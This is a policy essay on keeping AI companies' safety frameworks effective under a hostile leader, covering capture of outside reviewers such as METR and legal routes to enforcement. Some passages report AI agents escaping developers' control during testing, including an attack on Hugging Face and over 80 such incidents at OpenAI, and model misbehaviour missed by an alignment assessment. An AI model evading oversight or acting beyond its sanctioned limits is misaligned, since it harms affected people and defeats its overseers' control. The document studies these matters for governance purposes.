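Provisions that make a rule hard to loosen also make its mistakes hard to correct. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, didn't require the ASL-3 standard, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. If the later view was correct, entrenching the first policy would have made the company assign scarce security staff to the wrong problem.

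The first policy also had no threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, which Anthropic now treats as one of the most serious dangers. A one-way rule would have let the company add one. But drafters usually learn about new dangers and outdated precautions at the same time. A framework that can only grow will eventually require more work than its staff can do well, which gives an unsympathetic administrator a more convincing case for scrapping it.

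Entrenchment also favours whoever writes the framework first. Someone who dismisses the risks and takes over before the safeguards are in place could lock in weak ones, or require outside consent for any new threshold.

A framework should protect some of its parts more strongly than others. The amendment procedure, the duty to publish and the power to stop a release don't become obsolete when models improve, so they can have the strongest protection. Individual tests and benchmarks need frequent replacement, and the company should be able to change them quickly if an outside tester agrees that the new ones are at least as demanding. Thresholds should have intermediate protection, with changes requiring notice and taking effect only after a delay.

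Jefferson's idea of regular reconsideration is useful here too, as long as the old text stays in force until the company adopts a new one. If the framework expired unless the company renewed it, an administrator could get rid of it just by waiting.

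## Choosing outside checkers who will not be captured

A framework can let an outside body settle ambiguous wording, keep the tests secret and refuse waivers, but these powers do little good if that body gradually adopts the company's view of everything. Regulatory capture happens when a body meant to check an industry comes to serve the industry's interests. Most research on it concerns government agencies, but a private reviewer faces the same pressures and usually has less legal protection.

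### How checkers come to serve the companies they check

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that favours an industry is worth a lot to a few firms and costs everyone else a little, so the firms have more reason to organise than the public does. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five companies $40 million each and costs 200 million people $2 each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but only the companies have enough at stake individually to hire lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways mostly hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

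Officials' career prospects can also affect their decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had mostly pursued tougher outcomes, perhaps to advertise their skill.

A checker usually depends on the company for information too, because the company has the models, the records and the people who can explain them. Depending on it for money makes this worse. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI, with funding from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems. Their contract kept Epoch from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024. There was no evidence that the score was wrong, but Epoch later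 said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

The law professor James Kwak described a subtler process, cultural capture, in a chapter on the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators are more likely to adopt a view when it comes from people they identify with, see as higher in status, or know socially, even if nobody offers them anything.

Cultural capture is especially dangerous when the administrator sincerely thinks the risks are unreal. An alert reviewer may notice that a cynical executive is hiding something, but a sincere one has nothing to hide and can be relaxed, open and persuasive. The sincere executive probably also knows the technology better than the reviewer, and can point to years in which the predicted disasters didn't happen. Rules about fees and shareholdings don't prevent this kind of capture.

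### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which includes Kwak's chapter, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people allege capture far too easily. They want an accuser to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused this. Friendly relations between regulators and the industry don't prove any of these things.

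Stigler mostly had in mind industries that wanted regulation because it kept out competitors. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. An unsympathetic administrator would want this second kind.

Evidence about capture in AI policy mostly falls short of the book's standard. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which issues policymakers consider, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status. The experts worried mainly that regulation would be weak, absent or skewed towards some goals at the expense of others. The interviews show what informed people suspect but don't measure how much any policy changed.

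Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials against treating general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk, and that the draft lawmakers then approved did not treat them that way. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the text to change and that it changed in the way the company wanted. It doesn't establish that the lobbying caused the change, or that the earlier wording would have served the public better.

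### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to keep a checker honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants, and the auditors received a flat fee, set in advance, from a central pool. Independent engineers later revisited a random sample of the plants to repeat the measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

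Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Back-checks put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

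Some auditors worked in both groups, and the same auditor reported more truthfully under the new terms than under the old. A drafter should therefore worry at least as much about a reviewer's terms as about their character.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we don't know how well random assignment would have worked without the back-checks. The regulator could also fine or close a plant, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest reports. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Measuring AI risk is harder than measuring soot, because a second evaluator may reasonably disagree with the first. The second evaluator can still rerun a sample of tests or reread the same records, and a large unexplained difference between their findings would be a warning.

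### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and sometimes the expertise to check everything. Boeing had roughly 1,500 such employees. They acted on the agency's behalf, but Boeing selected and paid them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made that software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change.

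In 2020 a House committee reported several occasions on which Boeing's authorised employees had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure. But delegation was not the only cause, and outside officials can also be misled. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software, although a jury acquitted the one who stood trial.

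Boeing's certifiers worked under terms nearly opposite to those of the auditors in the Gujarat treatment group. The company picked them, paid them and controlled their careers. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the certifiers manufacturers select.

### Anthropic's conditions for reviewers

Anthropic now needs a similar approval, from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for its choice of Risk Report reviewers. Version 3.0 of its policy only required it to consult the trust and the board. The trust can refuse a weak candidate, but the company still draws up the shortlist and could keep proposing reviewers it likes.

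Version 3.0 sets three conditions for reviewers. They need significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. They must have incentives to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on it and similar companies. They must also have no conflict of interest. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors can have a financial stake in Anthropic, and those individuals can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

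A hostile successor could exploit gaps in these conditions. A firm that earns 90 percent of its income from AI companies would qualify, because it does not depend on them entirely. Friends, former colleagues and people hoping for a job at Anthropic next year could also serve. The expertise condition would exclude a complacent generalist but not a capable specialist who thinks the risks are imaginary.

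The policy is stronger on what reviewers see and must assess. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and they must comment on its reasoning and on whether the public redactions are justified. But they receive it up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Their review can therefore arrive 37 days after the board gets the report, which the chief executive has already approved. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished first.

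### What METR saw and concluded

METR has done most of this reviewing. It has generally agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, but it has also made substantive criticisms. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the chance of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low. But it found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report during the process, so METR published one review of each version and told readers to rely on the first.

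Jurkovic and colleagues' review of 20 October covered the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misaligned models. They worked only from the report's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk to be low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

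Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and those examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached that conclusion themselves.

In a second, much deeper project, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount.

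Anthropic redacted much of the resulting evidence, but the terms let METR disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The two projects differed in more than access, so they suggest a trade-off but don't prove one. A reviewer who sees only a finished report has few secrets to leak and little chance of finding what the report omits. A reviewer with employee-like access learns much more but can publish a smaller share of it. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra pointed out that readers can then judge the evaluators too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with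 hiring a friendly one.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI company, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of those companies.

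Gyges adds that METR grew out of an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, and the funder's main donors have invested in Anthropic.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these ties show an opportunity for capture but not capture itself. METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. METR also agreed each time that risk was low, but both a captured reviewer and an honest one would do that if risk was low. A back-check by an evaluator from a different social circle would help show which kind of reviewer METR is.

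The ties might also matter less under an unsympathetic administrator. METR's friends at Anthropic presumably take the risks seriously. A new chief executive who dismissed the risks would have little social influence over METR, and would be more likely to replace it with a like-minded reviewer. Gyges's point about removal therefore matters more to a drafter than the point about friendships.

### The shortage of qualified reviewers

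Strict independence rules may leave nobody to hire. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked at AI companies, hope to work at one, or have friends who work at one. Demand for these people is also growing, because the companies that signed September's White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Some people want to turn outside auditing into a profession. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It promotes outside auditing but does not conduct audits. Brundage and his co-authors proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from the limited outside testing companies already allow to audits rigorous enough to support a treaty between rival states. The levels would make it harder for a company to describe a week of limited testing as an audit.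 But AVERI can't supply trained auditors quickly, and its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

Cotra points out that auditors normally compare a company's claims with an accepted standard, but the science of losing control of AI has no such standards yet. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing evidence for now and leave certification for later.

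A drafter can ease the shortage of specialists by dividing the work. An ordinary accounting firm can check whether testing lasted 21 days, how many testers were on the payroll and whether the company published a report on time, and many accountants have no personal ties to people in AI. Specialists can then focus on judgments that require their expertise, such as whether the tests would have detected a dangerous ability. Anthropic has begun to divide the work by subject, using SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR. Accenture also has a commercial partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so its independence deserves scrutiny.

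Several developers could also share a reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A reviewer that studies four companies depends less on any one of them, though all four might prefer a lenient reviewer.

### The terms to write down

| Choice | Anthropic's arrangements in 2026 | Terms that protect better against a hostile successor |
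|---|---|---|
| Who picks | Anthropic proposes a reviewer for Risk Reports and the trust approves | An outside body assigns reviewers at random from an approved list |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | The company pays several years' fees in advance into a fund it doesn't control |
| Access | Six METR staff have employee-like access | The framework guarantees the same access, and reviewers may publish any refusal |
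| Who publishes | METR publishes, and Anthropic may redact non-public information | The reviewer publishes on a fixed date, and a second outsider rules on disputed redactions |
| Term | Version 3.0 sets none | Three years, with reviewers' terms overlapping |
| Dismissal | Anthropic can end the arrangement | Only for stated causes, with public statements from both sides |

Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a reviewer it expects to approve its safety argument. Suppose there are five qualified reviewers, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a borderline argument adequate. A reviewer drawn at random approves it 30 percent of the time. If the company can sound out all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Reviewers must understand the particular danger, so in some fields the draw may be between two people.

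METR's refusal of fees protects its reputation, but leaves it relying on donors and limits how many people it can hire. A fund also solves this problem, because money the company has already handed over can pay for staff and model use without giving the company a way to punish a harsh review. Whoever runs the fund then becomes worth capturing, so the company's chief executive shouldn't appoint that person.

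Under Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, six evaluators have company hardware and desks and can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The headline adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, though it could veto publication of the lighter review that METR published that month. Future leaders could withdraw these terms unless the framework guarantees them. Working beside Anthropic's staff every day could also lead to cultural capture, so a second reviewer should work from outside the company and check a random sample of the embedded team's findings.

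A long term protects a reviewer who criticises the company, but it also gives the two more time to become friendly. American law limits this risk in financial auditing by making the lead partner on an audit hand over to someone else after five years. It also makes audit staff wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a company they audited. A similar waiting period would suit AI reviewers, although it would make them harder to recruit because the best-paid jobs in the field are at the companies under review.

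Financial auditing also offers a useful model for dismissals. When a listed American company loses its auditor, it must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The former auditor then files a letter stating whether it accepts the company's account. A framework can require the same when a company dismisses a safety reviewer or the reviewer resigns, and it can ban confidentiality clauses that would keep the reviewer from answering honestly.

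If a reviewer leaves, any release that needs a review should wait until a replacement has finished one, as it should when a safety post is vacant. The outside body can name a substitute in advance, with enough access to the company's records to take over within days, so that a reviewer can't gain leverage by threatening to resign.

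## Giving outsiders the legal power to enforce the framework

A reviewer who catches a company breaking its framework can publish the finding, but only a court or a regulator can make the company stop or pay. Existing law offers several ways to bring a case, which differ in who can sue, what they must prove, and whether the company can avoid the case by amending its framework first.

### State laws that make a framework binding

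California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million the year before. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) allows only the state attorney general to sue for that penalty.

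New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of this. It sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives private citizens no right to sue. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

One definition in the New York law limits the marginal risk argument. A company may disregard the danger from information its model gives out if the public can already get it from a source such as a textbook, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

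Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and again only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its law, SB 315, differs in requiring a yearly outside audit, starting in January 2028 for companies already covered. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check both the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The company hires the auditor, which has the same drawbacks as when polluting plants in Gujarat hired theirs.

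Giving outsiders the power to enforce a framework doesn't stop a company from amending it first. The New York and California laws both give a company that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. An administrator whose model fails a threshold could apparently delete the threshold, release the model the next day, and explain both a few weeks later. The laws list topics that a framework has to cover but set almost no minimum for what the company must promise in it.

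A prosecutor can challenge the justification if it is misleading. Both states exempt good-faith statements only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere disbelief in the risks is not a complete defence.

Prosecutors also have to find out about a breach. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way of checking, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions.

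### A million dollars against a month of sales

As before, a penalty deters an administrator who sees no danger only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from the breach:

p × F > G

Suppose a company can earn an extra $90 million by releasing a model 30 days before its framework allows. If it has a 50 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, the expected penalty is $500,000. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would come out $89 million ahead.

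Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalties were once larger, though the original figures would not have deterred this release either. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the maximum in SB 53 was cut from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut from $10 million and $30 million.

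The required penalty is smaller if the company must also give up its gain when caught. It then keeps the $90 million only if it isn't caught, so the condition becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps its gain | Penalty needed if it must hand the gain over |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $180 million | $90 million |
| 10% | $900 million | $810 million |

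Better detection would make the law a much stronger deterrent, so Illinois's audits may matter more than its fines. A prosecutor might also count each day of a breach as a separate violation, but 30 days at $1 million each would still be far too little to deter a company. A public lawsuit can also hurt a company in other ways, such as by driving away customers and exposing embarrassing internal emails. But the company can't be sure of that harm in advance, and an administrator who expects the public to share their view of the risks may discount it.

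Unlike a fine, an order to withdraw the model takes away the reason for the breach. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so a prosecutor who wants such an order needs another law.

### A thinner document for the law

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In December, just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. Anthropic said the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

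Gallagher found the new document much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a reply in which Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The compliance framework does cover more kinds of danger than the current RSP, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons.

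Two months after the split, in February, Anthropic removed the implied pause from its RSP. The RSP was no longer the document it had put forward under SB 53, so the company could treat the change as outside the law's rules on amendments. In December Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". Anthropic made the February change openly and published its reasons, but SB 53 had little to do with that openness.

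A prosecutor could challenge the split because New York defines a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP arguably fits that definition too. The state also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could break the law even if the policy was not binding.

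The split is consistent with a worry raised about the first RSP, that leaders avoid making substantial promises they can't take back. If breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers have good reason to remove anything the company isn't sure it will do. This most hurts the people who would have kept the promise under a good leader.

Two documents are not necessarily worse than one. Suppose a voluntary policy contains 20 safeguards and a legal document contains eight of them. An unsympathetic successor would keep five of the safeguards in the voluntary policy and seven of those in the legal document. With both documents, the company has all 20 safeguards under a sympathetic leader and seven under the successor. The arrangement fails when the legal document contains almost nothing. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its legal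 framework, because the framework is easy to comply with.

A drafter should therefore put into the legal document the duties that place little burden on a good leader and are easy for a court to check. These include minimum testing times, publication dates, notice of amendments and the safety officer's power to stop a release. Ambitious research goals can stay in the voluntary policy.

### Europe's Code of Practice

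The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", among other duties. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy.

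Only the European Commission can enforce these duties. Under the Act as adopted, its enforcement powers began in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning Anthropic's third-quarter revenue all year, the maximum would be about $2 billion. Even with a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected cost of a maximum fine would be $200 million, more than the $90 million gain in the example. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

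A company can't remove its duty by amending the framework, because the duty comes from the Act. A signatory must send the AI Office each new version within five business days and explain the changes, and the Commission can still find the new safeguards inadequate. The company could escape the duty by leaving the European market, but that would be expensive. The bigger uncertainty is whether the Commission would fine a large American company anything close to the maximum over the US government's objections.

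### Suing over what the company told people

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws but not SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure sandboxes while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it broke its own internal policies. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

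OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In early December the case had just begun, and no court had tested the allegations.

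Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count many more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the violations.

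OpenAI could not have avoided these claims by amending its framework, because a new version doesn't make an earlier statement true. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a framework, though its outcome is less predictable. California won such a case against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer.

Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it in November, seeking court orders, not damages. They will have to show a loss of their own, but California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation having to divert staff time can sometimes count as one.

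Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly. Enforcement through the courts therefore has an awkward side effect, because executives who speak openly about the dangers give plaintiffs evidence that executives who think the dangers imaginary would not.

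Securities law similarly lets people who buy shares in a new offering sue over a material falsehood in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring its own case. In 2022 Boeing paid the commission $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

General promises are much harder to enforce than specific ones. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because the code was aspirational. A court would probably treat "We take safety seriously" the same way, but it can find a specific claim false, such as "Every model we released this year had at least 21 days of testing."

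Candid warnings also protect the company. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't warned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. Even that would enforce honesty more than safety, because a company could stop testing for biological weapons and comply by saying so.

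### Charters and agreements with attorneys general

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so even a small investment fund could bring a case.

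A lawsuit over a director's duty to weigh the company's stated purpose would be difficult to win. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty as long as some person of sound judgment would have approved the decision. A director who sincerely thinks a risk is imaginary can give it almost no weight. Shareholders can also amend the stated purpose if the board supports the change, by an ordinary majority unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders control just over half the general vote.

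OpenAI is subject to stronger outside enforcement because a charity controls it, and attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from the company in return for not opposing its restructuring in October 2025. On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's thresholds would permit it.

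OpenAI can't rewrite these commitments alone, which makes them harder to loosen than anything in its Preparedness Framework. But only the two attorneys general can enforce them, and an attorney general who lost interest could leave them unenforced. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a group of more than 50 organisations argued that the California agreement was already too weak to protect the charity's mission and asked Bonta to reopen it.

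### Contracts with customers, lenders and insurers

A company can also let particular outsiders enforce its framework by writing parts of it into contracts. A hospital group that buys access to a model could require 21 days of testing before each update, with a refund and the right to end the contract if the company skips it. The contract should refer to the framework as it stood on the day of signing. If it refers to the framework "as updated from time to time", the company can escape the commitment by amending the framework.

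Some bonds already penalize companies for missing climate targets. The Italian power company Enel issued bonds that would pay investors more if it missed a goal for cutting emissions. It missed the goal for 2023, and the interest rate on those bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. A similar penalty for breaking a safety framework would cost an AI company $25 million a year on $10 billion of debt. The penalty would be public and nobody would have to sue to impose it, but it's too small to stop a very profitable release.

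Insurers could charge more, or refuse cover, when a company departs from its framework. They have less influence over the worst outcomes, because an insurer that excludes catastrophes from a policy has no financial reason to prevent them. The nonprofits' complaint cites an admission in Anthropic's amended share filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

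Commercial partners may also agree to waive a breach. A customer that wants the new model is unlikely to insist on a delay, and a bank may accept a fee instead of enforcing the terms. A company that wanted to bind its future leaders could sign a contract with a safety nonprofit that has no interest in early access, and deposit money that it would forfeit for each proven breach.

| Legal route | Who can bring a case | Can the company escape by amending first? |
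|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | The state's attorney general | Mostly, but it must publish the change and its reasons |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | No, because the Act's own duties remain |
| Consumer protection law | Attorneys general, and private plaintiffs with a loss | Not for statements it has already made |
| Securities law | The federal regulator and investors | Not for statements it has already made |
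| Public benefit duties | Shareholders with a large enough holding | The board and shareholders can change the purpose |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | No, not without their consent |
| Private contracts | The other party | Only if the contract follows later versions |

### Twitter under a federal order

Twitter is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a legal order can survive a hostile change of ownership. In May 2022 it paid $150 million to settle federal charges that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts. It also accepted a new 20-year order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The order required a written privacy and security programme, reviews of new products for privacy risks, outside assessments every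 two years and regular reports to the agency.

Elon Musk bought the company that October and soon dismissed about half its staff. On 10 November the chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned. In a September 2023 court filing, the Justice Department cited sworn testimony from former employees that the cuts had left some privacy controls with nobody responsible for them, and that the company had relaunched its paid subscription service without following its normal security and privacy review.

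Staff did keep to the order in one important case. In December 2022 Musk told them to give outside journalists full access to the company's internal systems. Longtime security employees intervened, and the journalists had to rely on employees to look up material for them. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in February 2024 that carrying out Musk's instruction would have violated the order. The agency's staff had stopped asking about the episode once they learned how employees had handled it.

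The company, by then called X Corp., asked a federal court in July 2023 to end or loosen the order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. It accused the agency of harassment and cited testimony from an Ernst & Young partner who felt that FTC staff had tried to influence the firm's independent assessment before it began. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied the request that November, concluding that the court had no authority to rewrite the agency's order. He also did not excuse Musk from testifying.

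The order gave fairly junior people a legal reason to resist the owner, and the owner could not amend it. Neither is true of an AI company's voluntary framework. But the order bound the company only in part, since it didn't keep the senior compliance team in place or guarantee product reviews. Musk was also not a complete disbeliever, as he had assured employees that Twitter would obey the order. A drafter can copy the order's most useful feature by giving named employees specific legal duties, so that they would break the law if they followed an instruction to skip a test.

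### When the government dismisses the risks too

In January 2025, the FTC got a new chair, chosen by President Trump while Musk was working for the administration. This shows how quickly an enforcer's relationship with a company can change, though it doesn't by itself show that the agency treated X gently. A framework that depends on one agency could end up with unsympathetic people in charge at the company, the agency, or both.

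The federal government could also stop states from enforcing the framework. A White House executive order in late 2025 sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but Congress can override one (pre-emption). In March 2026 the White House asked for legislation that would pre-empt state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. When the Federal Communications Commission considered pre-empting state AI laws by regulation, 24 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

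AI companies have asked for pre-emption too. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law covered pre-emption in far more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that combined new federal rules with limits on state law. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised changes.

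Contract claims may survive federal pre-emption better than claims under state statutes. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer programme sued after the airline changed its terms and devalued miles they had already earned. Congress had barred states from regulating airline prices and services. The Supreme Court threw out the claim under Illinois's consumer fraud law but let the contract claim go ahead, because it enforced the airline's own promise rather than a rule imposed by the state. Whether that distinction would help an AI company's customers depends on the wording of any future federal law.

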